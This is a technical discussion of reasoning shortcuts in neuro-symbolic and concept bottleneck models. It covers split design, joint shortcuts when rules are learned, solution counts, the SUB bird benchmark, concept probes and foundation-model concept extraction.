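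The paper defines a set of new pairs for MNIST-Half but reports no results on it. On familiar pairs, the method raised concept F1 from 0.28 to 0.40, while label accuracy was already 100%.

Its only out-of-distribution scores come from a model trained on sums up to 8 and tested on sums from 9 to 18. The method got 1.4% of sums right, with a concept F1 of 0.08. These scores are weak evidence about grounding, because even a model trained with full concept labels got only 26% of sums right, with a concept F1 of 0.28. The digit 9 can't occur in a sum of 8 or less, yet about a third of the test pairs include it. And if the smaller digit always comes first, no digit above 4 appears first in training. The split breaks the requirement that every concept appear in training, so low scores could come from either wrong grounding or a lack of examples.

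### Driving scenes

All the evidence on these methods for street photographs comes from ordinary tests. On BDD-OIA, van Krieken and colleagues report concept F1 scores, out of 100, of 10.4 for DeepProbLog, 19.3 with BEARS and 18.5 for their diffusion model. BEARS was also slightly better calibrated, with an error of 16.0 compared with 18.9 for the diffusion model. Song and Hoehndorf reduced the task to six concepts and raised F1 from 0.31 to 0.36, while full concept labels gave 0.46.

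Concept scores this low could result from shortcuts, ordinary recognition errors, or both. It would help to score the same photographs under the emergency rule, where a corrected model should stop for pedestrians but drive past red lights. A model that only signals doubt should give an uncertain prediction about stopping when only one of the two is present, and the vehicle could then stop as a precaution.

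### Keeping the exposing split out of development

The XOR experiment shows how much tuning a method on the split it is supposed to pass could distort the result. Nine of the 20 independent models found the correct grounding by chance. If a developer trained five such models and kept the one with the best score on an AND test, the chance of at least one correct model would be 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%. In that case, the chosen model would read the digits correctly because it was selected on the test, not because the training method fixed the grounding.

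Choosing settings can leak information in the same way. BEARS has two weights that control how different its ensemble members are. Marconato and colleagues tried seven values for each and chose among them by label performance and ensemble diversity on validation data from familiar combinations, so they did not tune on the exposing split. Van Krieken and colleagues found that other ways of voting among their diffusion samples may improve accuracy on new pairs. Anyone who chose a voting rule for that reason would need a fresh split to measure the benefit.

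The fresh split should also expose shortcuts that the first one missed. More images of the same pairs would mostly repeat the selection test. For example, after tuning a model on new sums, a developer could freeze it and test it on subtraction. The developer should publish the results of every run, including those that failed.

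## Do such splits work when the rules or concepts are learned too?

When a neuro-symbolic predictor is given its rules, only its concepts can be wrong. Many systems also learn their rules. Some learn a truth table alongside the concepts, and concept bottleneck models learn their final layer. Wrong concepts and wrong rules can then together produce correct predictions. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call this a joint reasoning shortcut.

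A model fits the training data when β̂(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training support, where β is the correct rules and β̂ the learned ones. When the rules are supplied, only α can vary, but here β̂ can vary too.

### Subtraction in place of parity

Suppose a model has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. It is trained on pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. The model maps every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, then learns to subtract the second value from the first.

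| Pair | Model's reading | Correct answer (1 means odd) | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| odd, odd | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| odd, even | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| even, odd (not in training) | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

This training set follows the figure in the 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues. The survey's text instead describes a set in which the second digit is always odd, but that set would include even-odd pairs, which would rule out subtraction during training.

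A model with only two labels can't answer −1. It could instead learn to answer "odd" only when the first digit is odd and the second is even. That rule also fits all the training pairs, and it gives "even" for every new pair.

Here the split exposes the wrong rule but not the wrong concepts. With the correct parity rule, the model would get every new pair right from the same readings, because 0 + 1 is odd, even though it uses only two of the ten digits. A model that recognises all ten digits can also fail. A truth table for two digits has 100 entries, and training never uses the 25 for an even digit followed by an odd one, so those can take any value. When a model learns its rules, a low score on new combinations therefore doesn't show whether the concepts or the rules are wrong.

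### Why renaming the concepts is harmless

Swapping 0 and 1 in the XOR task is a shortcut when the rules are supplied, but it is harmless when the model learns the rules too, because the names of its internal values are then arbitrary and its rules use them consistently.

Bortolotti and colleagues build this into their definition of a correct solution. Each learned concept must match one true concept up to a one-to-one renaming of its values, and the learned rules must undo that renaming. The model may also list concepts of the same type in a different order. If ρ is the renaming, then α = ρ and β̂ = β ∘ ρ⁻¹, so for every combination, familiar or new,

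β̂(α(g)) = β(ρ⁻¹(ρ(g))) = β(g).

A test that keeps the learned rules will never penalise a model for renaming its concepts, but a test that attaches new rules can do so by mistake, because people write those rules using the intended names. For example, the swapped XOR model would fail the earlier AND test, although its concepts are as good as the intended ones.

The tester should therefore align the names before attaching new rules. Bortolotti and colleagues do this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching between predicted and true values with the highest total correlation. This needs some labelled images, which should not be test items. For the two XOR symbols, a single reliable example is enough.

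Alignment can't fix merged concepts. If a model labels all five even digits as 0, alignment can match that label to only one of them, so the other four stay wrong.

Skipping the alignment causes trouble when people reuse concepts. The survey describes a game in which an agent must reach a gem and a pickaxe before a door. The agent can swap its concepts of the two objects without losing reward, but the swap can do harm when someone reuses the concepts in a new task.

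### How many wrong solutions are there?

Learning the rules greatly increases the number of solutions. In one version of the parity task, the digits are 0 to 3, training includes every pair, and one network reads both images. When the parity rule is supplied, a map fits if it preserves every digit's parity or flips every digit's parity. In either case each digit has two allowed readings, so 2⁴ + 2⁴ = 32 maps fit, and 31 of them are shortcuts.

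If the model also learns a truth table with 16 entries, a solution consists of a concept map and a table. The map must never give an even and an odd digit the same reading. The table entries that the model uses must be correct, and the others can take any value.

| Different readings used | Concept maps | Free table entries | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 × 2¹² = 49,152 |
| 3 | 48 | 7 | 48 × 2⁷ = 6,144 |
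| 4 | 24 | 0 | 24 |

Only the 24 solutions in the last row are correct up to renaming. Most of the others differ only in entries that the model never uses, and ignoring those leaves 12 + 48 = 60 joint shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues report 63 ordinary shortcuts and about 111,000 joint ones. Their totals are about twice as high because they also allow the two positions to trade places. (Their text gives the digits as 0 to 4, but the numbers fit 0 to 3.)

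All 55,320 solutions answer every pair of these digits correctly, so no split made of new pairs could expose any of the shortcuts. A tester would have to align the readings and then test them on a different task, such as computing the full sum.

Digit addition has no joint shortcuts when training covers every pair and one network reads both digits. If the network gave two different digits the same reading, adding a third digit to each would produce the same answer, but the correct sums differ. The network must therefore give each of the ten digits a different reading, and the training sums then determine every entry in the table.

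Some of the formal theory for supplied rules also holds when the rules are learned. We can still count the solutions, and Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a task with no definite joint shortcuts has no blended ones either. Besides the usual assumptions about the data, their theorem requires that the inference layer is never more confident on a mixture of two concept combinations with different labels than on whichever of the two gives it more confidence alone.

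The solver check by Takemura and colleagues takes the rules as given, so a task that passes it may still have joint shortcuts for a model that learns its own rules. According to the survey, no one has yet analyzed joint shortcuts in terms of statistical learning, which would link label error to concept error. The case in which a model's set of concepts differs from the true set is also unexplored.

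### What trained models learn

On digit addition, Bortolotti and colleagues found concept F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.99, as expected for a task without shortcuts. Results on the parity task were very different, even though training covered every pair of digits. The rule score in the table below is the F1 of the learned inference layer when it receives the true concepts, after alignment.

| Model | Rules | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Concept collapse | Rule F1 |
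|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | supplied | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | learned | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | learned | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| The same with probabilistic logic | learned | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Self-explaining neural network | learned | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns a truth table, behaves almost exactly like the model that reads digits as 0 or 1. A collapse of 0.80 means it used only two of the ten digits. After alignment, one even and one odd digit would each have a recall of 1 and a precision of about one fifth, for an F1 of one third. The other eight would score zero, giving the reported average of 0.07.

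The model's rule score of about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give, doesn't mean that it learned the wrong rule for the digits it uses. The score tests all 100 entries of the rule table, but a model that reads every digit image as one of two digits uses only four of them. The other 96 can hold any value.

In a second experiment, the researchers held out all even-odd pairs and trained a concept bottleneck model. They varied whether the model received digit labels and whether its inference layer received rule labels, which pair the true digits with the correct answer.

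| Digit labels | Rule labels | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, so the model must have answered "even" almost every time, as it would if it had learned that only an odd digit followed by an even one gives an odd sum.

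The third row is the most useful for interpreting such splits. This model had labels for every digit but still did badly on new pairs, most likely because nothing in training determined what its inference layer should do with them. Even given the true digits, that layer had an F1 of only 0.31 on the new pairs, so the rules were at fault whether or not the concepts were correct.

The 0.97 in the last row may overstate how well the model generalises. The rule labels seem to have covered all 100 digit pairs. If so, the inference layer had already been trained on the new pairs in symbolic form. Every new pair also has an odd sum, so a model that always answered "odd" would get a perfect score on them, and its errors would show up only on the familiar pairs.

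Two other remedies, reconstruction and a loss term that encourages the model to use all its concept values, improved neither the concepts nor the rules. A third, contrastive learning, trains a network to treat altered copies of an image alike. It reduced concept collapse but had no other clear benefit.

### Birds with one attribute changed

Concept bottleneck models usually train on concept labels, but these labels don't ensure that a model learns the concepts. In CUB, a standard dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, developers commonly give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. A network can then recognise a blue jay and output the usual attributes of blue jays, including crown colour, without using the crown in the photograph. An ordinary test set contains the same species, so it doesn't reveal this error.

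Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, test it with generated images of familiar species in which one attribute has changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. They made the images in four steps:

1. They chose 33 species that an image generator draws well enough for a bird classifier to identify every sample.
2. They generated two images at once from the same random noise, one of the altered bird and one of a bird for which the new attribute is easy to draw. The method ties the two images together early on, gradually lets them separate, and discards the second.
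3. For each pairing of species and attribute, a model that answers questions about images checked 500 candidates. The researchers kept the 50 in which it was most confident of the new attribute.
4. Human annotators checked a sample, and the researchers dropped unreliable attributes and pairings.

SUB contains 38,400 images covering 768 pairings. Because the true attributes are known, SUB scores the concepts directly instead of inferring errors from wrong labels. All scores in the table are percentages.

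| Model | Concepts right, ordinary test | New attribute detected | Removed attribute not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model, parts trained separately | 96.7 | 40.8 | 51.6 |
| Bottleneck model, parts trained together | 96.9 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
| Bottleneck model, one network per concept | 79.4 | 0.4 | 100.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 81.3 | 45.7 | 87.2 |
| Human annotators | – | 94.0 | 96.8 |

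The last column gives the clearest sign that models predict the attributes a species usually has, whether or not the image shows them. The bottleneck model in the first row still reported the removed attribute in 48.4% of images.

A low detection score is weaker evidence. The model with one network per concept missed almost every new attribute but never reported a removed one as present, so it seems to answer "absent" nearly every time. Bader and colleagues stress that all the models detected new attributes less often than a coin toss would, but so will any model that rarely answers "present". It would help to know how often each model detects the same attributes on species that normally have them.

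Training bottleneck models on labels for individual photographs didn't solve the problem. These models detected 32.8% and 27.1% of the new attributes. The labels are noisy, though. Where the species label marks an attribute as present, the photograph's label agrees only 57.5% of the time.

Part of the drop could also come from the switch to generated images. This is less likely because the chosen species are easy to recognise. Testing on images of unaltered birds from the same generator would be a good control.

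These failures are not necessarily reasoning shortcuts in the narrow sense of the term. A model that outputs memorized attributes for each species gives the right concepts for every species in training and makes mistakes only on new combinations. It has still linked the name "yellow crown" to the wrong thing in the image, but measuring concept accuracy on familiar birds doesn't detect this error.

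### Reading concepts out of a plain network

An ordinary neural network has no outputs labelled as concepts, so testers use a probe, a small classifier that predicts concepts from the network's internal activations. They run labelled images through the frozen network, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to separate images that show a concept from those that don't. TCAV, the method used in rsbench, represents each concept as the direction in activation space that separates the two groups.

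The resulting score depends on the probe as well as the network. In the rsbench paper, Bortolotti and colleagues caution that TCAV can add noise, which partly explains why the plain network and the CLIP-based one had low concept collapse. The collapse metric counts a value as used if it appears even once. Suppose a network distinguishes only two of the ten digits, and a probe scatters 5% of 2,000 predictions evenly over the other eight. Each of those eight then appears about 12 times, and collapse falls from 0.8 to 0.

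Noise can also hide what a network has learned. On Kand-Logic, the puzzle about colours and shapes, the CLIP-based network had a label F1 of 0.99 but a concept F1 of 0.32. Guessing would score about 0.33, since there are three colours and three shapes. The network could hardly solve the puzzle without some information about colours or shapes, so the probe probably missed that information. A powerful probe can lead to the opposite error, because it can learn a concept from the labelled images even if the network hasn't learned it.

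Running the probe on two other networks helps to separate these effects. A low score on a network trained with concept labels suggests that the probe is too weak, while a high score on an untrained network suggests that the probe is learning the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. The tester should also try the probe on new combinations, since one trained only on ordinary birds may detect the species instead of the crown.

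Some probes for language models train without labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives a statement the probability p of being true and its negation the probability q. It minimises

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The loss is zero when one of the two statements gets a probability of 1 and the other gets 0. Truth meets this condition, but so does any feature that always holds for exactly one of them. If a text mentions a character with firm opinions, the probe could track which statement that character believes. To expose this, a tester needs statements that the character is wrong about. The loss is also zero if the probe swaps true and false throughout, but one labelled statement corrects this.

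### Foundation models as concept extractors

Large pretrained models can extract symbols without being trained through the rules. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) prompted such a model to name the symbols in an input, then passed those symbols to a program. On five tasks, they compared this with networks trained through the same programs. Training was more accurate on handwritten sums, handwritten formulas and leaves, and prompting was more accurate on family relationships and rendered objects.

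Some of the trained networks' correct answers relied on wrong symbols. On problems that Scallop, a training system, got right and the prompted model Gemini 2.0 Flash got wrong, Scallop's symbols were correct in none of the cases for family relationships, 14% for rendered objects and 16% for leaves. These aren't overall accuracy rates, because the comparison leaves out every problem that Gemini solved.

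The leaf program identifies a plant from the edge, shape and texture of a leaf. On the selected leaves, human judges found Scallop's description of the edge wrong 58.8% of the time and its description of the shape wrong 60.0% of the time, although it named the right plant. The judges agreed with one another about texture little more than chance would predict, so the photographs may not show texture.

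The survey by Marconato and colleagues attributes these poorly grounded symbols to prompted language models. In the experiments, they came from the trained networks.

Sometimes the program was at fault. In one story about a family, Gemini extracted the facts correctly, but the program could not derive the answer from them. Scallop reached the correct answer by adding a false fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son. The theory of reasoning shortcuts assumes that true concepts always lead to the correct label, and this example violates that assumption.

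A prompted model has not been trained on the program's answers, so nothing has pushed it towards errors that cancel out. A solver can still list the wrong maps that fit the program, but we have no particular reason to expect the model to follow one of them. Fine-tuning the model on the program's answers could push it towards such errors, a risk that Stein and colleagues acknowledge.

Pretrained models can still get basic concepts wrong. Bader and colleagues also ran SUB on models that match images with text, asking them to choose among the possible values of an attribute or "none". The best, EVA-CLIP, picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. The models chose the removed attribute in 18% to 27% of images, at least twice the rate expected from guessing. The survey cites two other studies from 2025, by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst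 and colleagues, in which models that process images and text failed to identify some basic visual concepts. These results predate the strongest models of late 2026, which would need to be tested separately.
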